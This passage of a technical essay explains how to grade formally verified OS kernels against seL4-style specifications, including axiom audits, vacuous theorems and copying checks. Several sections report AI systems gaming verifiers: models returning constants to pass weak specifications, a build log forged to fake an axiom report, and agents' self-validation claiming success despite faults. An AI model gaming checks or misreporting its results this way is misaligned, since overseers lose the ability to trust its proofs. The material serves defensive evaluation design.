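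xv6's page allocator already has such a condition during startup. While only one core is allocating memory, the specification keeps count of the free pages, and an allocation must succeed if at least one is left. Once all cores are running, the specification allows any allocation to fail, because another core may take the last page first. A stricter rule would have to define exactly when each request counts as having happened, and whether a free page was available at that moment.

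## When no proof arrives: telling a wrong kernel from an unproved one

Most attempts to prove a new kernel correct will get stuck on a goal that nobody has managed to prove. The candidate may have a bug, or it may be a good design that the specification excludes. The code may be right but the state relation or an invariant wrong. Or nothing may be wrong, and the prover stopped before finding a proof.

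A wrong kernel and an unproved one can look much alike. Suppose the specification requires the kernel to run the thread that has waited longest, and a candidate keeps its ready threads in a ring buffer with slots 0 to 63. The buffer currently starts at slot 63, with thread 4 in that slot and thread 7 in slot 0. Removing a thread should return thread 4 and move the start to slot 0.

| Cause | What happened | Where the proof stops | Is the goal true? |
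|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | The code moves the start to 64 instead of 0 | Show that the start is at most 63 | No, and a program can bring this about |
| Excluded design | The code returns the newest thread, 7 | Show that 7 = 4 | No, though the kernel may be perfectly usable |
| Missing invariant | The code is right, but the author never stated that the start stays below 64 | Show that the start is at most 63 | Only in states that the kernel can reach |
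| Prover gave up | Code and definitions are right | Show that the buffer now holds the old list without its first thread | Yes |

The bug and the missing invariant leave the same goal unproved. To tell them apart, the grader has to find out whether a program can drive the candidate into a state where the goal is false.

### Running the specification beside the kernel

The easiest check is to run the candidate and the specification on the same calls and compare the results. The specification then acts as a test oracle, a source of correct answers.

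seL4's developers could run their Haskell prototype with real programs. Klein and colleagues linked it to a simulator derived from QEMU, which imitates a computer's hardware. Compiled user programs ran in the simulator. When one of them entered the kernel, the Haskell code computed the result and changed the simulated registers and memory as a real kernel would have done. Part of Iguana, an embedded operating system, ran this way.

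A candidate kernel with seL4's interface can run the same compiled programs as seL4, so a grader could run each program on both and compare the two kernels after every kernel entry. The timer would have to interrupt the program at the same instruction in both runs, because otherwise a difference in speed alone could make the runs diverge.

Comparing only registers and user memory can miss an error for a long time. Suppose a program copies its capability to object A, and the candidate wrongly records the copy as a child of the untyped capability U. Both kernels report success. The error becomes visible only if the program revokes its original capability to A and then tries to use the copy, which the revocation should have deleted.

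The grader can catch this error immediately by translating both kernels' states into abstract states after each call. Daum and colleagues' abstraction function does this for the executable specification, and the candidate's author supplies one for the candidate. If the abstract states differ, the fault may be in the author's function rather than the candidate, which the grader can check by continuing the run with the revocation. The candidate is wrong if the copy still works afterwards; otherwise, the function probably misreads the candidate's data.

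The same runs can test the invariants. If an invariant fails in a real run, either the code has broken it or the author stated it wrongly, so trying to prove it would waste time.

seL4's abstract specification is nondeterministic, so it may allow several results where the Haskell prototype chooses one. If the candidate agrees with the prototype, its behavior is allowed, because the executable specification refines the abstract one. If they disagree, the candidate may have made a different permitted choice, so the oracle must check whether its result is one of those allowed. An abstraction function makes this fairly easy, because the grader then knows the abstract states before and after the call and only has to check that one step.

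Without an abstraction function, the grader must track every abstract state that fits the results the program has observed. Suppose a program revokes a capability with 20 children, and the revocation stops partway. Under the loose specification, almost any subset of the children may be gone, so there are about a million possible states (2²⁰). When the program finds that a particular child is gone, about half of those states remain. The candidate fails only when no possible state is left.

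Specifications inside a proof assistant can also be slow to run. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes tests whose inputs have matching Rust and Lean forms. The tests limit the size of numbers and sequences so that Lean can evaluate them. Small tests miss bugs that take many steps to appear. If the faulty ring buffer starts at slot 0 at boot, the kernel first reads past the end of the array on the 65th removal. The bug in mC2's ticket lock appears only after about four billion tickets.

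Comparison can continue after grading. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) uses formal models of the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp for monitoring, and a grader could monitor a deployed kernel in a similar way.

### Solver counterexamples

A solver can go straight to a rare state without running the kernel for billions of steps. Serval, which Nelson and colleagues used to verify their ports of CertiKOS and Komodo, in effect asks its solver for a state that satisfies this formula:

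`RI(c) and AF(c) = s and AF(f_impl(c)) ≠ f_spec(s)`

If no such state exists, the code matches the specification for this operation. If one exists, the solver returns actual values for the registers and memory. The solver can also run out of time, in which case we don't know whether the code matches.

Nelson and colleagues also applied Serval to existing code whose authors had not planned for verification. They found 15 bugs in the Linux compilers that translate BPF programs (small programs that users load into the kernel) into machine code for two types of processor. The developers confirmed and fixed the bugs, and Nelson and colleagues used the counterexamples to write new tests.

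Counterexamples for a kernel are harder to interpret because they start from a mid-operation state that satisfies the author's invariants but that the kernel may never reach. For the missing invariant in the table, the solver might return a state whose ring buffer starts at slot 70. If nobody can find calls that lead to that state, the author adds the invariant that the start is at most 63 and runs the solver again.

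If the code is right, this counterexample disappears. If the code has the bug from the table, the solver now returns a start of 63, which the next removal changes to 64. A test program can reach this state by adding and removing threads 64 times after boot, so the failure is real.

This process may not end, because deciding whether a kernel can reach a state can be as hard as the original proof. A grader can also use the solver to search for a violation within, say, five calls after boot. Any violation it finds is real if the models are accurate, but a search this short would miss the ring buffer bug.

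### Proving that a candidate fails

A failed test is strong evidence against a candidate, but the simulator or the comparison program could be wrong. A proof assistant can rule out errors in the comparison by checking a proof of this statement:

`For some sequence of events, the candidate can produce a visible result that the specification does not allow.`

The statement contains no state relation or invariants, so mistakes in them can't cause a wrong verdict. Forward simulation can also fail for an acceptable kernel, and the statement avoids this problem. If the specification is deterministic, the prover only has to give the events and show that the two results differ. If it is loose, the prover must show that none of the permitted choices leads to the candidate's result.

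*SeQLean* (2026) uses this kind of grading for pairs of database queries. It counts a pair as proved if Lean accepts a proof that the queries are equivalent, and as refuted if Lean verifies a specific case where they differ. The remaining pairs stay open. A kernel grader could use the same three verdicts.

In work presented in November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers and their AI agents, called AlphaProof Code, reached both positive and negative verdicts on libsignal, a much larger program that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how they verified it. They worked on the library as compiled for 64-bit ARM processors, with a small amount of code around it.

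The agents first defined in Lean how the processor's instructions, memory, system calls and Linux processes behave. The researchers and agents then wrote specifications for Signal's cryptography and about 1.2 million lines of Lean to reason about the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect the compiled instructions to the definitions of the processor and the Linux process.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the agents proved properties of the compiled code concerning what an attacker can learn. Signal describes two properties of this kind as main goals of its protocol. Forward secrecy protects past messages if someone later compromises a device, and post-compromise security protects future messages after a past compromise.

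Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof covers the protocol's initial key exchange and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. It reports that people have to trust about 26,000 lines of definitions and specifications, or 0.4% of the total. The proof treats low-level cryptographic operations as assumptions, so a bug in one of them could go unnoticed.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, an AI system that proved the correctness of curve25519-dalek, a low-level library that Signal uses, without changing its executable code. Given contracts (conditions that each function must satisfy) and a trusted library of basic definitions, the system finished the proof in hours. This proof is separate from DeepMind's Lean proof and can't simply be added to it, because it is written in Verus and covers only the portable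 version of the code.

According to ETV Bharat, human experts reviewed every specification in the DeepMind project. Agents also audited the proof and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers' conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and most of their effort went into the specifications. A grader who uses an existing kernel specification avoids much of that work.

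The project took four weeks, but the researchers had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. According to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), Google would not disclose the cost. It is therefore hard to say what a similar project would cost a grader.

### One specification, several versions

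The researchers also took an isolated copy of the code and put back two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the code was insecure. The Indian Express says only that the older versions could not be formally verified, which can also happen to a correct program if the prover gives up. Libnanews supports ETV Bharat's account, reporting that the modified versions violated the expected properties.

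If the stronger account is right, the same security requirements were used to grade three versions of one library. The current version passed and the two faulty ones failed, each with a proof. This would be good evidence that the requirements exclude at least some bad code, and that AI systems can prove real compiled code wrong. A grader could check a kernel specification the same way, by putting known bugs into seL4 and asking for proofs that the modified kernels fail to meet it.

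However, the three versions had nearly the same design, and the researchers chose bugs they already knew about. An independently written implementation of Signal's protocol would be a closer match for an independently written kernel, because it would store its data differently and might contain bugs that nobody was looking for.

A proof that a kernel is correct is also likely to need more invariants that span the whole program than a proof about a cryptographic library. A library function relies on an operating system to protect its memory, and DeepMind's proof assumes that Linux behaves as the Lean model describes. A verified kernel has to provide that protection itself, against arbitrary programs, and its operations share far more data than library functions do.

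Proving a kernel wrong may be easier than proving a cryptographic library insecure, which may require describing an attack and what the attacker learns from it. If the kernel's specification is deterministic, one run that violates it is enough. But that run may include millions of instructions, especially if it starts at boot, so the grader should look for a short program that triggers the failure.

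Any messaging library that lets an attacker read secret messages is faulty, but a kernel that violates its specification may only return a different error code or run threads in another order. The grader can't tell from the proof whether this is a bug or a valid design that the specification excludes.

To find out, the grader can write a second specification that leaves the disputed choice open. For the kernel that runs the newest thread first, this could be the set specification, which allows any ready thread to run. If the kernel refines the second specification and the security properties people need still hold for it, the design is probably acceptable. The kernel still fails against the frozen target, but the grader can report the second result alongside the failure.

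### When neither proof exists

Some candidates will remain open after all these checks. How much a missing proof then counts against the candidate depends on how good the prover is. Let `p` be the probability, before the attempt, that an operation is correct, and `q` the probability that the prover finds a proof if it is. The prover never finds a proof for an incorrect operation. If it finds none, the probability that the operation is correct is:

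`p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)`

Suppose `p` is 50%. If the prover succeeds on 90% of correct operations, a failed attempt lowers the probability to 9%. If it succeeds on 20%, roughly the rate of He and colleagues' system on seL4 theorems with long proofs, the probability only falls to 44%. The grader would therefore learn very little from a similar system's failure to prove a difficult kernel operation.

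The grader can estimate `q` by giving the prover seL4's own operations with their proofs removed, as long as the prover didn't learn those proofs in training. Better provers would make failed proof attempts more informative. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) discusses a similar problem for AI-designed data systems, where the specification describes only abstract states and each new design needs its own proof. It proposes a library of reusable proof patterns so that AI systems don't have to rediscover the same arguments for each candidate, but leaves the library's design as an open problem.

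### Partial marks

A candidate may still deserve some credit if a few of its operations are neither proved nor refuted. The grader could mark each operation as proved, refuted or open. But a proof about one operation assumes that the kernel's invariants hold when that operation begins, and any other operation could break them.

Suppose a small kernel has ten operations and the author proves nine. One invariant is that the ring buffer contains only existing threads. The tenth operation, which deletes a thread, leaves the thread's number in the buffer. After the first deletion, the kernel may try to run a thread that no longer exists. The nine proofs no longer apply, because they all assume the invariant that the deletion broke. A mark of 90% would therefore be badly misleading.

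The grader should therefore give each operation two marks, one for matching the specification when the invariants hold and one for preserving them. All the proofs must use the same state relation and invariants. Otherwise an author could choose convenient invariants for each operation and prove all ten, even though the proofs don't combine into a proof of the whole kernel. The invariants must also hold after boot.

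With these rules, nine proved operations give a useful guarantee if no program in the system can use the tenth. seL4's separation-kernel specification applies this idea by removing every system call except notifications. If the candidate's author disables deletion in the code and proves that programs can't reach it, the reduced kernel can pass against a specification that omits deletion.

Counting proved operations can mislead in another way. He and colleagues' results suggest that authors and AI systems tend to finish the easy operations first, so a kernel with most of its operations proved may still have most of the proof work ahead. The grader should therefore list the unproved operations along with the percentage proved.

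Marks are more independent when parts of a program share little state. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Its developers compile each code generator as a separate function, so when they change one function, Lean mostly rechecks only that function's proof. seL4's proofs are harder to separate because its operations share invariants.

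CertiKOS's layers confine many invariants to a single module each, so grading by layer is more reliable than grading by operation. But a proof about a layer assumes that the layers below it are correct. If the fifth of 37 layers, counting up from the hardware, is unproved, only the first four have a complete proof. The 32 layers above it may have valid proofs too, but what those proofs guarantee about the running kernel depends on the fifth layer.

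## When a proof arrives: checking what the pass is worth

When a proof assistant accepts a submission, the stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a page about seL4's verification, warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The grader therefore has to check the assumptions, the theorem and the definitions that the candidate's author wrote.

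### Added axioms and skipped proofs

An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. If a submission contains the axiom "revocation deletes every descendant", the proof about revocation takes one line and provides no evidence about the code. A placeholder such as *sorry* makes the assistant accept a single step without proof. Rocq and Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used only by its lemmas, and skipped proofs appear in the same list. The grader compares this list with the axioms agreed beforehand.

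The submission must not be able to influence the axiom list. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), language models propose solutions with Lean proofs, and the first version of the audit read the axiom list from the build log. But a Lean file can print any text while it builds, including a forged axiom report, and the audit accepted a proof of `False`. The developers replaced this audit with a separate program that gets the list directly from Lean. They also added a test submission with a false axiom, which the audit must reject. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) similarly runs its Rocq audit in a separate process, so changes that the proving agents made to their Rocq session can't affect it.

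Sometimes the proof assistant itself has a bug. Before version 4.20.0, one of Lean's search commands could report success without producing a properly checked theorem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) traced at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this flaw. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports another suspect proof from the same family of models, caught because the placeholder appeared in its axiom list. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version of Lean, checking the axiom list, and running comparator, a Lean community tool that allows only a conservative set of axioms.

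Some assumptions are legitimate. According to *Which code is verified?*, every C function in seL4's verified build has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or is never called. The functions with assumptions access the hardware directly or run only at boot. A candidate's author could abuse this by moving the difficult part of revocation into a function and labelling that function as hardware access. The grader should read every assumed function and reject any that does more than its label suggests.

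The verified code must also be the code that runs. A C kernel's build options determine which parts the compiler includes, so an author could verify one configuration and ship another. The grader can prevent this by building the kernel from the exact files that the proof covers.

An agent can complete a proof and still fail to fix the working code, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. Their agent had to fix a bug in a Python project and also prove a small separate program that models the required behavior. With help from a second model trained to complete proofs, it produced a complete proof in up to 88.1% of attempts on new tasks, but a fix that passed the project's withheld tests in at most 72.5%.

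Someone other than the pipeline's developers should try to break all these checks. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built checkers for the output of automatic solvers. The agents' own validation reported full success every time, yet four of six independent reviews found faults. In one case, two parts of the pipeline read a specially written symbol differently, and a false result received a certificate.

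### A state relation that proves anything

The candidate's author also writes the state relation, and a bad one can make a wrong kernel pass. Take an operation that hands out numbered tickets:

`Specification: n := n + 1; r0 := n`

`Candidate: r0 := 7`

Here `n` is the kernel's private counter, and `r0` is the register in which a program receives its ticket. Both start at 0. The candidate is clearly wrong, since it hands out ticket 7 every time. But each of these relations satisfies the step condition:

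| State relation | Why the step condition holds | What excludes the relation |
|---|---|---|
| No states are related | The condition applies only to related states | The initial states must be related |
| All states are related | Any two resulting states are related too | Related states must agree on `r0` |
| States are related if they agree on another register, `r1` | Neither side changes `r1` | Related states must agree on `r0` |

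If the grader fixes the initial state and requires related states to agree on `r0`, no relation works. The initial states must be related, so the step condition requires the states after one call to be related too. But those states disagree on `r0`, which is 1 in the specification and 7 in the candidate.

In a real kernel, the grader has to fix the registers and memory of every program. *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel* (2020) connects the memory in its specification to the machine's physical memory through the page tables. For a program p and a virtual address v that it can use, the requirement is roughly:

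`specification memory(p, v) = physical memory(page table of p, applied to v)`

The grader should also require the relation to find the page table by starting from the processor register that points to it. Otherwise an author could have the relation read a correct but unused table, while the processor uses a different one that exposes another program's memory.

Leaving even a small region of memory out of the relation can matter. If the relation ignores the buffers through which seL4 threads exchange longer messages, a candidate that never copies those messages could pass. Later steps might not expose the fault either, because seL4's original model lets a program do anything with the memory it can access, and so already allows whatever the program does without its message.

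The record of a process's visible state in Kaashoek and Zeldovich's xv6 proof is a useful checklist. Besides registers and memory contents, it includes each page's read, write and execute permissions. A relation that compares the contents but not the permissions could still hold for a kernel that makes read-only pages writable.

A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Such theorems, called vacuous, are common enough to need a routine check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of Lean benchmarks and found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, including vacuous theorems, false statements and unsound axioms.

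*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for contradictory assumptions that involves replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and rerunning the proof. For a kernel, the grader would keep the assumptions about hardware and startup but replace "the candidate refines the specification" with an unspecified claim P. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory. The test can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use, so the grader should also ask for a proof that at least one state satisfies all the assumptions.

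### Invariants at boot

Every operation can preserve an invariant that is false when the kernel starts. Suppose a candidate's proof relies on the invariant that the ready buffer always contains at least one thread, because the idle thread never leaves it. Every system call preserves this, but the boot code doesn't add the idle thread. The kernel then reads an empty slot the first time it selects a thread to run. The proofs about the system calls are correct, but they don't apply to this kernel because it starts in a state that violates the invariant.

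Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents made a similar mistake with xv6's crash safety. Their theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that after every restart the disk contained a fresh copy of the original file system instead of whatever the crash had left there. The agents had noted the problem in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read all of it and found out only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were complete.

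Requiring a proof about the boot code is realistic, since the seL4 team proved an earlier version of seL4's boot code correct down to an executable specification. Without such a proof, a test can boot the candidate with different amounts of memory and check the invariants in each resulting state.

The xv6 proof starts at power-on, with the kernel's bytes in memory and most registers holding arbitrary values. This exposed a bug that a theorem assuming correct boot code would have missed. The boot code failed to turn on a processor feature that updates page-table entries automatically, so on hardware that follows the RISC-V standard, the kernel would have received exceptions it couldn't handle.

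### Operations that never return

The forward-simulation condition begins "if the implementation can step from c to c′". An operation that loops forever never reaches a c′, so the condition holds for it automatically. A kernel that hung on every system call would satisfy this form of refinement.

The grader therefore needs a second condition:

`If R(a, c), J(a) and I(c), then the candidate's code for this event finishes.`

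For example, suppose revocation deletes one descendant at a time until none remain. The author can prove revocation finishes by showing the number of descendants falls with each deletion. If a bug leaves the number unchanged, this proof fails, but the step condition would still hold.

The seL4 team used the specification to prove that every system call terminates. The result applies to a candidate's code only if the refinement theorem rules out endless loops that the specification doesn't have. CertiKOS's contextual refinement rules them out, and Serval avoids the problem by requiring a fixed bound on every loop.

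Kernels with several internal steps per operation need the same care. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) notes that its kind of refinement assumes newly added events terminate. Without that assumption, a kernel could do internal work forever and never produce the result a program is waiting for.

Locks can also stop a kernel from responding. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem does not rule this out, but their specification for acquiring a spinlock (a lock that a core waits for in a loop) requires every core to take spinlocks in a fixed order. This prevents two cores from each waiting for a spinlock the other holds.

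### What the specification leaves unsaid

Even a sound proof does not rule out every fault. The table shows the remaining gaps and how they could affect a candidate. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists most of them.

| Outside the theorem | What could still go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Each revocation searches every capability in the system | Benchmarks and a worst-case analysis |
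| Timing | A call takes longer when another program's secret is 1 | Timing measurements |
| Boot code | The kernel fails to start on some boards | Boot tests, or a separate proof |
| Assembly code | Leaving the kernel restores the wrong register | Review, tests, or a proof about the binary |
| Caches and address translation | The processor uses an outdated entry | A more detailed hardware model |
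| Devices that access memory directly | A disk controller overwrites the kernel | Verified drivers, or hardware that restricts the devices |

People have carefully reviewed seL4's unverified low-level code by hand. A new candidate may make the same assumptions, but nobody has reviewed its code like this or used it for years, so the assumptions are riskier for the candidate.

Fast and slow kernels can both satisfy a specification that doesn't mention time, as seL4 does with and without its fast path. Timing leaks are harder to address. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) explains that a deterministic specification can preserve confidentiality only if it includes all the information the kernel's decisions depend on. How long a call takes depends partly on the contents of the processor's caches, which seL4's specification doesn't describe.

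More detailed hardware models can reveal more bugs. After xv6 loaded a new program, a core could still run instructions that an earlier program had left in its instruction cache. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's model includes these outdated instructions, and their verification found the bug. A model without an instruction cache cannot represent this failure, so a proof based on one would miss it.

The hardware model can also be wrong. In RISC-V International's model, one core could restore a page-table entry that another core had just cleared. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed this. They also checked their whole machine model by running short test programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor design, then proving that the model allows the results they observed. A grader could reuse such tests for any candidate on the same hardware.

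After a pass, testing should concentrate on the unverified parts. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean. The application code had no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs outside the part the proofs covered.

### When AI systems exploit a weak specification

A pass is worth little if the specification also accepts useless kernels, and AI systems can learn to exploit such gaps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewarded a model when a verifier accepted its code. When specifications were weak, the model sometimes wrote code that returned a constant or did nothing, and still received the full reward. In other tasks, the supplied files already contained a function that performed the required task, so the model called it.

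Ma and colleagues designed their reward to discourage two other forms of cheating: changing the specification and assuming what the proof should establish. A complete, honest proof scores at least 2, and an honest partial attempt scores between 0 and 1. A submission that changes the specification scores at most 0, and one that assumes its conclusion scores at most −2.

This audit can't detect code that exploits a weak specification, because such code leaves the specification unchanged and has a valid proof. For example, an AI system trained to get kernels accepted might submit a kernel that only ever runs the idle thread, which seL4's older loose specification allows. The grader should also run ordinary seL4 programs on the candidate kernel and check that they make progress.

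### Copying from public kernels

The sources and proofs of seL4 and CertiKOS are public, so they are probably in language models' training data. An AI system asked for a new kernel could produce a paraphrase of seL4 with different names and slightly rearranged code.

Copying from seL4 doesn't affect correctness, because the proof covers the candidate's code wherever it came from. Copying can make the proof easier, because a candidate that keeps seL4's data structures can reuse more of seL4's proof.

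Copying does matter if someone wants two kernels that fail independently, for example to run both and compare their results. A candidate that copies seL4's boot code or assembly may also copy mistakes that neither proof covers.

It matters even more when the grade is meant to measure an AI system's ability. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes an AI system that proved part of a compiler correct. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the system wrote 7,800 lines in about four days, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. But the first prompt told the system to study that earlier proof and use the same technique. The result shows that the system could adapt a known proof to a related problem, which is useful but easier than finding a new one.

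To detect copying, the grader can compare the candidate's functions, data structures and invariants with seL4's, ignoring names and formatting. Similarities such as matching error codes and object sizes prove nothing, because the specification requires them. Better evidence comes from shared choices found only in seL4's code, such as how it arranges the fields within a capability's 64 bits or divides an operation into helper functions. A shared mistake in the boot code would be especially suspicious.

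The significance of matching choices depends on how likely an independent author is to make them. Suppose the grader finds ten such choices, all unrelated, and the candidate matches seL4 on every one. If an independent author had a 50% chance of making each choice, all ten would match about once in a thousand cases. If each choice were so natural that 90% of authors would make it, all ten would match about 35% of the time. The grader could estimate these chances from other kernels whose authors had not seen seL4.

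It also helps to isolate the AI system. The grader can run it without internet access, remove seL4's implementation from its files, and record everything it opens. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) uses isolated workspaces and warns that leaked information can invalidate measurements of ability. However, isolation can't remove what a model learned in training.

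A changed specification is a better test of ability. For example, the grader could require new children in the derivation tree to go after their siblings instead of before them. A kernel that copied seL4's insertion code would then fail, and the AI system would have to change both the code and the invariants. The grader would have to repair the existing proofs about the specification, so this would be a separate test from the frozen target.

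Ma and colleagues' results show why such tests matter. After training on Dafny programs, their model solved 92.4% of a new set of Dafny tasks but only 36.6% of a similar set in Verus, a language it had not trained on. Some of what it learned did transfer, since it had scored 17.2% on the Verus tasks before training. But its Dafny score alone would have greatly overstated how well it could handle Verus.
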